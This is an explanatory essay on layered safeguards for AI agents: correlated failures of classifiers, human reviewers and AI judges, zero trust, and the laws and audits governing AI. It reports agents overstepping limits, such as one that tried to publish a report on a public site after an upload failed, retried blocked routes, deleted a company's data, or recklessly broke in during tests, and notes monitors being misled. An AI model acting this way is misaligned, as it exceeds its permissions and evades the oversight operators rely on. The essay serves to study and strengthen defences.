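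In May 2026, CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, published *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* with partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. They advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency until security practices mature. This may mean not yet using agents for tasks that could cause permanent harm.

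## How much protection do several imperfect layers give?

An operator who gives an agent useful access will usually rely on several imperfect layers, such as a classifier, a delay on deletions and a backup. The simplest way to estimate their combined protection is to multiply their miss rates, meaning the share of dangerous actions each layer lets through. If one layer misses 10% of dangerous actions and a second misses 10% of those that reach it, 1% get past both. A third layer with the same miss rate would reduce that to 0.1%.

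The protection that several imperfect layers give depends on how often they fail together. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) calculate that ten safeguards which each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in ten billion. This holds only if the layers are independent, meaning that each is no more likely to fail on the actions the others missed than on any other actions. If all ten always failed on the same occasions, they would still fail together one time in ten, and nine of them would add nothing. Real layers fall somewhere between full independence and complete overlap.

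### Failures that hit every layer

A common-cause failure happens when one cause defeats several layers at once. Suppose an engineer sets up an agent's filter, access limit and backup with the same administrator password, and the agent finds that password in a file. All three layers could then fail within a minute.

The beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, is perhaps the most common way to allow for this across industries, according to Rausand and Lundteigen's lecture slides on reliability engineering, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. The model assumes that a share β of each layer's failures comes from causes that defeat every layer, and that the remaining failures are independent.

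If two layers each have a miss rate p, a dangerous action can get past both in two ways. A common cause may defeat both layers, which has probability βp. Or each layer may fail for its own reasons, which has probability (1−β)p for one layer and (1−β)²p² for both. Adding the two gives:

P = (1−β)²p² + βp

With p = 0.1 and β = 0.1, P is 0.0081 + 0.01, or about 0.018, nearly twice the 0.01 that multiplication gives. The gap widens with more layers.

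| Number of layers | Actions missed if independent | Actions missed if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

Extra layers shrink only the first term of the formula. The second term, βp, stays at 1% however many layers the operator adds, so the combined miss rate can't fall below that. To get below 1%, the operator has to make the layers better or give them less in common. At the same β, two layers that each miss 5% would together miss 0.7%, which no number of layers that each miss 10% could achieve.

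Engineers look for common causes of failure by listing what the layers share, such as a design, a piece of software, a maintenance crew or a location. They then try to separate the layers or build them differently. For an agent's safeguards, the list would include the underlying model, the instructions, the login details and the person who configured everything.

The value of β often comes from expert judgment or a checklist. The 37-question checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, gives values between 0.5% and 5% for the electronics that make decisions, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and the parts that act on those decisions. Rausand and Lundteigen mention complaints that the scores seem arbitrary. Nobody appears to have published comparable values for AI safeguards, so the 0.1 in the table is only an illustration.

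The model is also crude because it assumes that a common cause always defeats every layer. A fault in a base model might defeat two classifiers built on it, but it wouldn't damage a backup in another building. For a varied set of layers, the floor may therefore be lower than βp.

### People and a classifier on the same commands

Anthropic showed one dangerous command to each of 1,053 testers, so the failures shared by people and the classifier can be counted directly. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people refused only six that the classifier allowed. The other entries in this table follow by subtraction.

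| | Classifier caught it | Classifier missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person caught it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person missed it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6% of all the commands. If their failures had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They caught six, or 5%.

Adding human reviewers to the classifier cut the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%. If the reviewers' misses had been fully independent of the classifier's, the rate would still have fallen only to 9.5%. The larger problem was that the reviewers caught so little, so even a fully independent reviewer who caught no more than they did would be a weak second layer.

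If all 1,053 commands were different, chance would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in 100 studies. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, a single command that looked harmless to both people and the classifier could account for much of the overlap.

The people and the classifier also judged the commands separately, which is unlikely in practice. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it. A user who knows that a classifier has already passed a command has a reason to skim it, so the benefit of the second review could be even smaller than 0.6 percentage points.

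### When does a layer count?

Chemical companies also had to decide which safeguards' failure probabilities they could multiply together. In the 1990s they developed layer of protection analysis, a simplified method that uses order-of-magnitude estimates. An analyst takes one accident scenario at a time and estimates how often the event that starts it will occur. The analyst then multiplies that frequency by the chance that each independent layer fails when needed, and decides whether another layer is needed.

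Suppose a tank's filling controls fail once in ten years. An alarm that prompts an operator to stop the flow fails one time in ten, and an automatic cut-off fails one time in 100. Multiplying these rates gives one overflow in 10,000 years. But if the alarm and the cut-off read the same level sensor, a stuck sensor would disable both. An analyst would then count only one of them, perhaps the cut-off, and expect one overflow in 1,000 years.

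According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), a layer counts only if it can stop the scenario independently of the initiating event and of every other layer. AIChE also requires the layer to be reliable, auditable, protected against unauthorised access and subject to proper management of changes. Most of the failures in earlier sections would violate at least one of these requirements. For example, there is no good reason to count a sandbox that nobody has checked since a configuration change.

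Whether a layer counts can depend on the scenario, as the safety consultancy Primatech notes. A backup may count fully when an employee types the wrong dates into a booking system, but not at all when an agent misuses a token that can delete both the bookings and the backup, because the event that starts the accident also removes the protection. The testers' approvals would not count either, since a method that works in orders of magnitude would round an 86% miss rate up to 100%.

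Specialists find these judgments difficult too. *Is It Really an Independent Protection Layer?* draws on more than 15 years of work with the method and reports that analysts are often confused about the required attributes. An operator applying the method to AI safeguards for the first time should probably have someone else check the list.

The all-or-nothing rule suits equipment better than AI models, which are rarely fully independent or fully redundant. Ghanem proposes measuring the overlap between the system that does the work and the one that checks it. The tester divides the rate at which the checker misses the first system's own flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws planted from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio indicates shared blind spots.

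A similar calculation for the two checkers in Anthropic's study gives a ratio of 1.1, because people missed 95% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 86% overall. The ratio is close to 1 even though the people's catch rate fell by more than half, from 14% overall to 5% on the commands that the classifier missed. When a layer misses nearly everything, the ratio can't rise much, so an operator should compare catch rates as well.

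Ghanem also warns against assuming that checks are independent because separate teams or companies do them. Verification standards have long relied on this separation. But two companies with separate managers and budgets may license the same AI model, and their checks may then miss the same flaws.

### Do AI safeguards fail together?

Dung and Mai judged seven alignment methods, which aim to make a model behave as its designers intend, against seven conditions under which a method might fail. Three relatively cheap methods shared almost all of these weaknesses. One trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, another uses an AI system's ratings, and the third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three work best when judging an answer is much easier than producing it, and could fail if a model behaves well in training but generalizes incorrectly to new situations.

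Some methods, such as debate and representation engineering, shared few weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Representation engineering changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai suggest combining the two, though it is an open question whether debate works in practice. A method that shares few weaknesses with the others can add more protection to a layered system than a slightly more reliable one that shares many.

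This analysis rests on the researchers' judgment, and they call it exploratory. Two methods that can fail under the same condition may still fail on different occasions when it arises. Experiments on models that judge text provide more direct evidence of shared mistakes.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, mostly on whether the second sentence followed from the first. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

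Kohli converts this overlap into a number of effective votes. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the judges are worth k / (1 + (k−1)φ) independent judges. Here φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. As k grows, the result approaches 1/φ, so even a very large panel with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.6. This ceiling corresponds to the floor in the beta-factor model.

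Some of the models' errors may have been reasonable readings, because the sample deliberately included sentences that people disagreed on. But ambiguous sentences don't seem to be the whole explanation, because the panel was again worth about two votes in a different test, where the models chose the better of two answers.

Larger studies support this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some agreement is natural because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others. A greater concern for oversight is that the mistakes of more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different developers.

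Shared mistakes also affect how models judge each other. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had models mark answers without access to the solutions. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51%, compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen model). Across nine judges, models gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A checker that would have made the same mistake as an agent may likewise approve the agent's unsafe action.

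### Does a different developer's model help?

An operator might try to avoid shared errors by using one developer's model to check another's. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested this with 15 models that judged whether statements were true, using two methods to read their verdicts from their internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

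Their formula shows why the benefit was so small. If two checkers each miss a fraction p of dangerous actions and their errors have correlation ρ, the fraction that both miss is p² + ρp(1−p). If each checker misses 10%, both miss 4.2% at a correlation of 0.36 and 3.3% at 0.26. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each checker misses only 5%, both miss 2.0%. A checker that misses less can therefore be a better choice than one from a different family that misses more, even if it comes from the same family as the first checker.

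In the beta-factor model, a joint miss rate of 3.3% would correspond to a β of about 0.28, nearly three times the highest value in the hardware checklist. This figure is only a rough indication, because judging statements differs from judging commands, but it suggests that an operator should not take β from a standard for sensors and valves.

Layers that tend to fail together can still be useful. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program and often made mistakes on the same inputs. In the repeat, coding agents wrote 48 versions, which the researchers ran on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if their errors were independent. Even so, letting three versions vote cut the average number of failures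 from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible trios never failed.

Ron and colleagues' result looks more encouraging than Kohli's partly because they compared trios with the average single version, while Kohli compared the panel with its best member, which matched or beat the panel. Adding weaker checkers may not help an operator who knows which one is best for the job, but a vote protects an operator who doesn't know from relying on a bad one.

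Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification that every agent received. An operator can create the same problem with vague instructions. In the November test of permission checkers, most unauthorised actions broke an unwritten rule, so a second or third checker reading the same instructions would probably have missed them too.

Layers also need to be able to detect the danger. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated assistant that answers questions from company files. Filters on the user's question and on the answer do nothing to stop the assistant from opening a file the user has no right to see. Only access control on each file reduces successful attempts, from 100% to 2%. These numbers are assumed, not measured, but the arithmetic is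 sound, because multiplying by a miss rate of 100% leaves the overall miss rate unchanged. A layer that adds no protection can still do harm, since the two filters together block 4.9% of legitimate requests in the simulation.

### An agent that tries another route

All these calculations treat a layer's miss rate as fixed. That is reasonable for a cable barrier, because a driver who hits it doesn't back up and look for a gap. But a capable agent may try another route when the first one fails. Anthropic describes a case in which its agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, which the classifier blocked. Nothing suggests that the agent meant to leak the report; it was trying to finish its task.

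A layer's protection can fall quickly when an agent keeps trying. If a classifier misses 11% of dangerous actions, and an agent makes three different attempts at the same forbidden result, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.89³, or about 30%. After five attempts it is 44%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that the agent doesn't give up. Anthropic says its agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user instead. Stopping an agent after a few blocks in a row would still limit the risk from repeated attempts.

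Past miss rates can also mislead because the tests use actions that earlier agents proposed or researchers invented, and a newer agent may propose different ones. If it tends to avoid whatever the classifier blocks, the dangerous actions that remain will be the ones the classifier recognises least well. An agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends several independent, overlapping layers for AI, but considers this approach unlikely to be enough on its own because the approach focuses on preventing accidents and malfunctions.

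The objection is strongest against layers that have to recognise a bad action and weaker against layers that limit what any action can achieve. An agent might find ten ways to delete a database, but a backup outside its reach could restore the data after any of them.

Safeguards can also improve in response to attacks. Anthropic strengthened its classifier after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, shared attacks that had succeeded. Apollo then tried attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of those it would previously have missed, and missed about 2% of those it would previously have caught, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had studied. But the miss rate changes as attackers and safeguards adapt, so an operator has to keep measuring it.

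### Assume breach and verify every request

Security engineers are used to opponents who adapt. Companies once relied heavily on a protected network boundary, and an attacker who got through it could often move freely between the systems inside. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), written for NIST, the American standards institute, describes an alternative called zero trust, which assumes that an attacker is already inside. The system does not trust a person or program just for being on the company's network, and it checks the identity, permissions and security condition behind each request. It also applies least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access it needs.

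For an agent, this means that the system holding the data checks every request, whatever the agent was allowed to do a minute earlier. Every route to the data should end at a check, so designers don't have to predict which one the agent will try. A later NIST guide describes 19 example systems built with 24 collaborators using commercial technology, so the approach is practical, though evidently a lot of work.

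The PocketOS deletion shows that verifying an agent's identity adds little protection when its permissions are too broad. The agent's token was genuine, so a system that only confirmed the agent's identity would have let the request through.

Even with well-chosen permissions, a correctly identified agent can act outside its task. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) identifies this problem in zero trust systems, which mostly check who is making a request and in what circumstances. For example, an agent that has a legitimate need to edit customer records can edit the wrong ones. Deciding whether an edit serves the user's purpose takes judgment, so the system again depends on a classifier or a human reviewer, and the two can make the same mistakes.

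The checking system can itself become a common cause of failure. If every request goes through one decision service, anyone who corrupts that service or its rules can defeat all the checks at once. Rose and colleagues list this among the threats that remain under zero trust, along with stolen credentials and the use of software agents to administer the system. They also list how attackers will respond to zero trust as a subject for further research.

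*Agent-ZTA* (2026) points out a further difficulty with delegation. If one agent passes work to a second, which passes part of it to a third, the later agents may keep valid credentials after the first is compromised. Each request then looks legitimate on its own, although the authority behind it can no longer be trusted. *Agent-ZTA* proposes passing changes in security status along the chain to contain the damage, but this works only once something has detected the compromise.

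## What do laws, audits and penalties add, and where do they fail?

Safeguards cost money and slow people down, so an operator under pressure may leave them out. Laws, audits and penalties can make that choice more expensive, and they can apply to companies that would never adopt a safer design voluntarily. But most of the new AI rules require companies to write, report or arrange something, and few limit how much damage a system can do once somebody breaks a rule.

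### What the rules require

A rule can require a design (such as a working stop button), a procedure (such as regular monitoring) or a document (such as a published safety plan). A company can write the document without changing its system.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it mainly requires | How breaches come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027) | Designers and operators of high-risk systems | A design from designers, procedures from operators | Regulators' checks, logs, incident reports |
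| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers of the largest models | Documents, and procedures the developer chooses | The developer's own reports, whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers of the largest models | As in California, with faster incident reports | Reports from developers and the public |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Developers of the largest models | As in New York, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | Auditors, reports, whistleblowers |
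| White House accord (September 2026) | Companies that volunteer | Procedures | Outside auditors |

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a design for oversight. *Article 14*, as amended and published online by the European Commission, requires designers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively, even under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The people overseeing a system must be able to override or reverse its output and stop it in a safe state. For an agent, the safe state matters as much as the stop, because stopping halfway through moving a database could do more damage than letting the agent finish.

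The European Commission's *Article 26* places separate duties on operators. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if it seems to present a serious risk, report serious incidents and keep logs for at least six months.

These rules don't apply until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as education and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). They also cover only a minority of systems. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites an official estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. A coding agent that looks after a car rental firm's bookings would probably not be among them.

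The three American state laws apply to developers of frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that New York's law doesn't cover companies that only use such models or build applications on them. Most operators of agents therefore have no duties under it.

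A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, but it decides most of what the framework contains. It must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California. California also protects employees who report safety problems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of AI developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The audit must also assess the developer's internal controls. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that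 the audits check whether companies comply with their own standards. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass easily, while one with an ambitious framework might fail.

Few outsiders will see full audit or incident reports. Illinois requires developers to publish a redacted audit report but exempts incident reports from public records law, and New York's incident reports are also exempt, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, since a report might describe a weakness nobody has fixed. But secrecy also means other companies may learn little from each incident beyond the anonymised summaries officials publish once a year.

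The main federal commitments are voluntary. Newsday (2026) reported that an order in June 2026 let the government examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release if the developer agreed. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected that the review framework was confidential. Companies signed the White House accord later that month. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies are to hire auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors will check.

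### Incidents that nobody has to report

The state laws set a high threshold for a critical safety incident. In New York and Illinois, the term covers tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control with the same result, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

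The four break-ins by Anthropic's models during security tests would probably not have qualified. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and Anthropic describes the models as reckless, not as deceiving it to escape its controls. The deletion at PocketOS would not have qualified either. Developers must also send officials regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These could reveal some lesser incidents, but only if the developer includes them.

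This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to find weak safeguards early. An open internet connection can lead to a few stolen database rows in one test and a much worse loss in another. Sweden's road authority studied every fatal crash, and there were enough of them to learn from. Catastrophes caused by AI should be far rarer, so a regulator that waits for them will have little to learn from until it is too late. A lower reporting threshold would produce many more reports, most of them trivial, and the regulator would need staff to read them. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported that New York's office got its first full-time employee only in September.

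### Do companies keep their promises?

The most systematic study of voluntary commitments covers an earlier set, which 16 companies made to the Biden White House from 2023 onwards. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over 50%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the companies scored zero.

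A company may score zero because it protected its weights but didn't disclose how, which can be sensible for security. The scores therefore measure visible compliance and may understate actual compliance. But outsiders can't tell whether a company that discloses nothing has protected its weights, and the commitments gave nobody the power to inspect.

Binding rules can also fail if nobody enforces them. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. Employers must notify candidates, have an independent auditor test the tool for bias each year, and publish a summary of the results. The law doesn't require them to stop using a tool that the audit finds biased, though other discrimination laws may.

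For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these documents at 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, which applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer that has published nothing may use no such tool, may have interpreted the definition narrowly, or may be ignoring the law. The researchers called this "null compliance" because nobody outside the company can tell which it is.

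New York's state comptroller then audited the city department responsible for enforcement. The audit, published in December 2025, found that the department had received two complaints in about two years. When auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls went to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

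A complaint-based system works poorly for hiring tools because rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved. The same would be true of many AI safeguards. Customers can't tell when a company has turned off its agent's classifier, so a regulator that waits for them to complain will rarely find out.

Local Law 144 is only one city's law, with a first fine of at most $500, and the state laws threaten far larger penalties. Still, it suggests that a duty will be hard to enforce, however large the penalty, if its scope is vague and each company decides for itself what it covers. Europe may face a similar problem. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies asked to document human oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

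### Can a law make oversight work?

Ben Green, a public policy researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks laws requiring human oversight may do harm even when companies obey them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies. Some prohibited fully automated decisions, some required that officials be able to overrule the algorithm, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. All of them relied on people being able to catch an algorithm's mistakes. Green reviewed the experimental evidence and concluded that people mostly can't, because they defer to bad advice and often override good advice.

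Green's second and more important point is that requiring oversight that doesn't work can make matters worse by giving a flawed system an appearance of safety. An agency that could not justify letting an unreliable algorithm decide alone can justify using it with an official in charge. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official, who had little chance of preventing it. Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to show that the algorithm was suitable for the decision and that the proposed oversight worked in tests. The public would then review that case before the agency could use the algorithm.

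The experiments on AI advice and Anthropic's test of permission prompts support the first step. The second is harder to test, because nobody can observe which systems agencies would have rejected without an oversight requirement. It is still plausible, and people who advise companies have noticed the same attitude. One complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea".

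Defenders of these laws can reply that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person, as Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). A human decision-maker can also explain a refusal, treat the person affected with respect, or keep a service going when the software fails. Someone denied a benefit may reasonably want to talk to an official even if the official is no more accurate than the algorithm. This argument is stronger for welfare decisions than for reviewing an AI agent's commands, where the user is there mainly to catch mistakes.

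The EU AI Act also doesn't rely on oversight alone. Its oversight requirement, Article 14, is aimed particularly at risks that remain after the designer has met the Act's other requirements. Designers must enable the people overseeing a system to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that this will achieve much. Designers may treat it as a duty to display a notice, which tired people would probably ignore. The explicit duty also applies only to the designer, who controls the interface, and not to the operator, who controls workload, training and how long people have for each decision. Laux and Ruschemeier think the operator's duty to provide competent, supported overseers plausibly includes dealing with automation bias, though this isn't explicit in the legal text.

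Proving a breach would also be difficult. One bad approval doesn't show that a person was biased, since careful people make mistakes too. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine the conditions of oversight, including the time stamps on decisions. If a log showed someone approving 200 requests in ten minutes, a regulator would have good evidence that the person wasn't reading them. An operator could then make people wait before clicking, so the log would look normal even if they still approved requests carelessly.

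They argue that because Article 14 says oversight must be effective, courts should interpret it as requiring effective measures. This would answer much of Green's objection. An operator could then comply only by testing whether its reviewers catch planted errors, and reviewers who missed most of them, as Anthropic's testers did, would not count as a safeguard. It is not yet clear whether courts and standards bodies will adopt that reading.

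### What speed cameras and breath tests achieve

Road safety provides good evidence that rules can matter, despite Green's objection and the weak enforcement in New York. A Cochrane review of 35 studies, *Speed Cameras for the Prevention of Road Traffic Injuries and Deaths* (Wilson, Willis and colleagues, 2010), found fewer crashes near cameras in every study that measured them. Crashes causing death or serious injury fell by 11% to 44%. Authorities often install cameras after a bad year, so regression to the mean probably exaggerates some of these results. The review also rated the quality of the studies as moderate at best.

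Drivers also learn where the cameras are. Some brake at the camera and then speed up again, which researchers call a kangaroo jump. Alena Høye's meta-analysis, *Speed Cameras, Section Control, and Kangaroo Jumps* (2014), found that fixed cameras reduced crashes by about 20%, with a smaller effect further away. Section control measures a car's average speed between two points several kilometres apart, so braking briefly doesn't help the driver. It reduced crashes by about 30% and those causing death or serious injury by 56%.

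A yearly audit of an AI company is like a fixed speed camera. The company knows when the audit is coming and can restore neglected safeguards the week before. Continuous records of whether each safeguard was on would be more like section control, which measures a driver's average speed over a stretch of road.

Police can also reduce drink-driving by making it likely that drivers will be tested. *The Effects of Drink-driving Checkpoints on Crashes* (Erke, Goldenbeld and Vaa, 2009) combined earlier studies and estimated that checkpoints reduced alcohol-related crashes by at least 17%. Australia's results were better than most. When New South Wales introduced random breath testing in 1982, police carried out roughly one test a year for every three drivers, with heavy publicity. Henstridge, Homel and Mackay (1997) estimated that fatal crashes initially fell by 48%. The estimate depends on a statistical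 model of what would have happened otherwise, but only a very large error would remove the effect.

The chance of being caught seems to matter more than the size of the fine. When Norway raised its fixed penalties for speeding, Elvik and Christensen (2007) found no clear effect on how many people sped. This helps explain why random breath tests have worked and Local Law 144 mostly hasn't. A driver in Sydney could expect to meet a checkpoint eventually, while an employer in New York had little reason to expect an inspection.

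Countries that design forgiving roads also enforce their traffic laws. PIARC's *The paradigm shift to Safe System*, from the World Road Association's safety manual, attributes most of the gains in road safety in many countries to enforcement, road engineering, safer vehicles and better emergency care, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed. It also notes that governments in the 1950s and 1960s relied mainly on rules, penalties and publicity, wrongly believing that these could solve the problem. PIARC's *Safe System* says the road system should eventually protect even people who break the law, but in the meantime gives priority to people who obey it and people endangered by others' violations.

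Sweden combines the two approaches, in effect using speed cameras partly as a design feature of the road. A comparison with the Australian state of Victoria (Belin et al., 2010) found that Victoria used hidden cameras to make drivers feel that police could catch them anywhere, while Sweden put clearly marked cameras on dangerous stretches to help drivers keep to the limit there.

### Weighing enforcement against design

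Safeguards can protect people from reckless users, but they can't make a company build them. A cable barrier stops a drunk driver whether or not the driver fears the police, provided the road authority has chosen to install one. Similarly, a separate backup limits the damage from a careless user or a disobedient agent, but only an outside rule can constrain a company that leaves out the backup to save money. Enforcement is therefore probably most useful when aimed at the companies that choose the safeguards, and least useful when aimed at users who click through prompts.

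The maximum fines in the Illinois and New York laws look modest. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* puts the limits in Illinois at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) gives the same limits for New York. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, the same share as $100 for someone who earns $50,000. The EU's maximum for breaching the duties on high-risk systems is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Bad publicity may worry a large developer more than the fines in either place, but only if the breach becomes public.

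Law has a clearer advantage in accountability. A well-designed system can keep a mistake from doing lasting harm, but courts still have to decide who should compensate the people it fails to protect. Logs, published frameworks and incident reports give courts evidence, but they can mislead a court that treats complete records as proof of a safe system. In Illinois, only the state can sue under the new law, so someone harmed by a breach would have to rely on other laws.

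Legal compliance and technical safeguards both cost money, and the costs are hard to compare. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a European Commission estimate that compliance costs €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. A small company might pay less than that for a separate backup and narrower access for its agent. But the estimate includes duties that may themselves prevent harm, and a company that skips them may never discover that its backup doesn't work.

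Design can usually adapt faster than law. Railway extended its undo period to deletions by software soon after the PocketOS incident. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards on high-risk AI, and by October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. These delays were one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the postponement gained time without correcting the law's excessive demands. Someone who thinks the demands are reasonable could object that the postponement leaves people unprotected for longer.

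Laws can also go out of date. The American laws define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. If developers learn to train equally capable models with less, those models could fall below the threshold while posing the same risks. New York may find it easier to adapt parts of its regime because, unlike California, it gave its oversight office broad power to write rules.

Competitive pressure is the best reason not to leave design entirely to companies. If two companies sell similar agents and one adds a ten-minute delay to every outgoing email, customers who want speed may choose the other. A legal requirement would impose the delay on both, so neither would lose business by being careful. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, for example, allowed the company to adjust its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards,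 under conditions that included publicly acknowledging the change.

The same pressure affects the law. The NYU center reports that New York dropped an audit requirement from the RAISE Act after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced. An order by President Trump also directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. A safeguard built into a product's architecture may survive such changes better than one that exists only because a state requires it, though a company under pressure can remove built-in safeguards too.

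### Could the law require systems that tolerate violations?

Some laws already require designers to plan for people who disobey. American car safety rules require manufacturers to crash-test cars with both belted and unbelted dummies, because regulators knew that many people would not wear a belt. The unbelted test measures the forces on the dummy with one safeguard missing, so the manual's instructions to wear a belt don't affect the result.

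That rule also shows that a test covering only one kind of violation can lead designers to put other people at risk. To protect an unbelted adult man in a crash at 30 mph, manufacturers fitted powerful airbags. These killed some people in low-speed crashes that were otherwise survivable, including children and short drivers sitting close to the wheel. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety counts more than 290 such deaths between 1990 and 2008, most of them in cars built before 1998. Airbags saved far more people than they killed, and regulators later changed the tests to allow gentler airbags and to include smaller dummies.

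Financial regulation is a closer model for software. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks and many other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to test their backups periodically and, when restoring data with their own systems, to use systems kept separate from the original system. PocketOS was not a financial firm, but these two requirements address the weakness that made its founder think the data was lost.

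The AI Act contains part of this approach. Article 9 requires designers of high-risk systems to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then to control the remaining risks, and to provide information and training. This resembles the road engineers' ranking, with warnings last. Article 15 mentions backups and fail-safe plans as possible ways to make a system robust but doesn't require them. Neither article sets a limit on the damage that may follow when a safeguard fails.

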